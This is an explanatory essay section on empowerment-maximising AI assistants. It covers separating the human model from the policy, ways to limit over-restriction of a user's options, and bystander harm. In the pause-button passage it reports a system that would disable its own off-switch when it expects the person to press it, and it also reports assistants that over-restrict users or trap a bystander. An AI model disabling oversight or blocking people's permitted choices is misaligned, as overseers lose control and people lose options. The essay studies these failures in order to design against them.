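An obvious safeguard is to stop the part of the system that earns the score from changing the part that models the person. Heitzig and Potham train the system in two phases in the 2025 version of their proposal. It first learns how the modelled person would act in pursuit of each goal, then keeps that model fixed while it learns its own policy. They chose this order partly to keep the learning stable, but it also prevents the policy from raising its score by changing the model to make the person look more skilled.

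Separating the two phases leaves two problems. The first phase takes β as given, so any error in β carries over into the second. The policy can also still search for situations in which the fixed model overestimates what the person can do.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter separation. Its predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, and its training depends only on a fixed set of data and its starting assumptions. The predictor is never rewarded for what happens after someone acts on a prediction. Separate code controls how the predictions are used and withholds an answer if the predicted risk of harm is too high.

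Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden goals. One assumption is that dangerous predictors are rare because they would have to make many coordinated errors. The guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power. Training a capability model this way wouldn't reward it for flattering the user, but the model could still overestimate beginners' abilities if its data came mainly from experts.

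A strict separation is also hard to combine with learning about individuals, because the system has to update its estimate from choices that depend on the menu it offered. A reasonable compromise is to fix the updating rule in advance and use new choices only as evidence, so that the power score never influences which rule or ensemble the system uses. A short menu could still produce too little evidence to justify a longer one. Heitzig and Potham recognise the more general problem that predictions used in decisions change what happens, and suggest counterfactual queries to the world model as a possible remedy.

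### Ways to limit caution

Even an honest estimate will sometimes be wrong, so the designer also needs to limit what it can do to people. The main options have different side effects:

| Limit | Error it reduces | Error it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Soft maximisation | Both errors, when the estimate is wrong | Both errors, when the estimate is right |
| Long-term power must not fall | Over-restriction through lasting cuts | Clutter that an optimistic forecast seems to justify |
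| Confirming instead of removing | Over-restriction, and failures from slips | Clutter for people who misunderstand the options |
| Keeping hidden options reachable | Over-restriction | Some clutter for beginners |
| An expiry date on restrictions | Long-lasting over-restriction | Clutter after each expiry |
| Letting the person overrule the estimate | Both errors, if people know their own skill | Clutter for people who overrate themselves, and over-restriction for people who underrate themselves |

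**Soft maximisation.** Heitzig and Potham's system chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β_r × score), where β_r sets how strongly it favours the highest-scoring action. Suppose its estimate is w = 4, it can offer 3, 15 or 63 options, and its score counts only the person's current power. With β_r = 1, it offers more than 3 options 42% of the time, which would help someone it has underrated. But it also offers 63 options 10% of the time, even if the person is a beginner. With β_r = 5, it offers more than 3 options only 5% of the time, which would do little to help an underrated expert. This randomness is a crude protection against a wrong estimate because it doesn't depend on how uncertain the estimate is.

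**A constraint on long-term power.** The constraint in Heitzig and Potham's appendix compares an action's expected future with a future in which power stays at today's level for ever. With one person and the simplest parameter values, the system may take an action if

expected sum of γ_r^t × 2^(−I_t) ≤ 2^(−I_now) / (1 − γ_r)

I_now is the person's power today, I_t is their power t steps after the action, and γ_r is the system's discount factor. This constraint allows a temporary loss that leads to a lasting gain, unlike a rule that forbids any loss at any step. Suppose the least skilled person practises with 15 options instead of 3, and this eventually doubles their skill weight to 8. With γ_r = 0.99, the constraint permits up to 41 steps of practice before they move to their new best menu of 7 options. But the constraint relies on the system's own model to predict the improvement. If the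 prediction is too optimistic and the person learns nothing, they lose 0.85 bits at every step.

**Confirming and hiding instead of removing.** Extra presses generally do less harm than missing options, and they can also make a longer menu usable. Suppose the system acts only when the person picks the same option twice in a row, and starts the round again if the picks differ. Alternatively, it could show 3 options and put 60 more behind an entry labelled "More". Heitzig and Potham don't calculate either case, but with γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, their formulas give these levels of power:

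| What the system offers | w = 4 | w = 16 | w = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own best menu | 0.39 bits | 2.06 bits | 3.99 bits |
| 14 options | −0.40 bits | 2.06 bits | 3.24 bits |
| 15 options, with two matching picks | 1.52 bits | 3.56 bits | 3.81 bits |
| 3 options and "More" | 0.05 bits | 1.98 bits | 4.08 bits |

No single menu without these features can keep everyone's regret below 0.78 bits. The menu with "More" keeps it to 0.34 bits. Requiring two matching picks from 15 options keeps it to 0.18 bits and makes the two less skilled people much better off than their own best menus would. A designer who is unsure of a person's skill may therefore gain more from changing the interface than from refining the average.

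Both results depend on generous assumptions. Requiring matching picks, like asking for confirmation, helps with independent slips but not with misread labels. The least skilled person would also need about 22 picks on average to get a match, which is acceptable under the discount for delay but which many people would find intolerable. The "More" entry works only if people know to look there. If the most skilled person looks for hidden options only half the time they need one, their power drops from 4.08 bits to 2.64.

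A restriction with an expiry date ends unless new evidence supports it. Suppose a system limits someone to 3 options for 50 choices, then offers 15 options for the next four choices and reviews the results. A person who needs the short menu loses an average of 0.06 bits per choice. An expert whom the system has wrongly restricted gets a chance to show their skill after 50 choices, when they might otherwise have waited indefinitely. Restrictions on dangerous options, such as deleting files, shouldn't lapse just because a timer has run out. For those, the system could ask the person or require a separate check.

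**Letting the person overrule the estimate.** The system could show people when it has shortened their menu and let them restore the missing options. This brings in knowledge that the system lacks, though people may misjudge their own skill. A beginner who asks for 63 options loses 2.53 bits, so going back to the shorter menu should be just as easy. The system can treat a request for more options as evidence of skill, but it shouldn't treat silence as agreement, because many people never change a default.

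The system's objective may not protect this right. Heitzig and Potham analyse a system that can enable or disable its own pause button. Having the button gives the person one more bit of power, but pausing the system takes away its help. In one of their examples, the person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system leaves the button enabled only if it predicts that the chance of the person pressing it is below about 1 in 11. It is therefore most likely to disable the button when it estimates that its help adds a lot of power and that the person is likely to press the button.

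A system that underrates someone could reason in the same way about a button that restores their options, because it would expect them to use the button to harm themselves. The designer should therefore make the right to overrule a fixed rule that the power score can't change. Heitzig and Potham also suggest penalising the system when people hold wrong beliefs about how others will behave. This would encourage it to share its model of human behaviour with them, and people can object to an estimate more effectively if they can see it.

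### When helping one person disempowers another

All of these measures protect the user, but the system's actions also affect other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an assistant that helps one person while a bystander pursues their own goals. The three share a small grid with walls and movable boxes, and the assistant is trained by reinforcement learning. One version of the assistant maximises the user's effective empowerment, which depends on how people actually behave, and another infers the user's goal and helps them reach it.

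Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when it maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
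| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no reason to harm anyone, but in some layouts it stayed on the bystander's goal, and in others it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user. The simulation was simple and looked only three steps ahead, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. The results still show that an assistant can help its user and leave someone else worse off, even when it makes no error about the user's skill.

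The last row also shows how much the results depend on an assistant's model of the bystander. The assistant that estimated the user's empowerment assumed that the bystander moved at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that it therefore allowed for the bystander's movements in advance and had less reason to freeze the bystander. The assistant that inferred goals probably treated those movements as interference. The assumption of random movement was wrong, since the simulated bystander planned efficient routes to their goals, but it seems to have accidentally protected the bystander.

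Hedging over the user's skill would not have helped the bystander, because the objective did not include the bystander's power. Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the assistant had previously disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached their goals.

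Heitzig and Potham's proposal counts other people as well as the user, and it gives most weight to those with the least power. With their inequality parameter ξ set to 1, reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain to one other person who also started with 1 bit. But the system must then model every bystander's abilities, usually with far less evidence than it has about the user. If it overestimates what a bystander can do, it may assign no harm to blocking the only route that person could have used.
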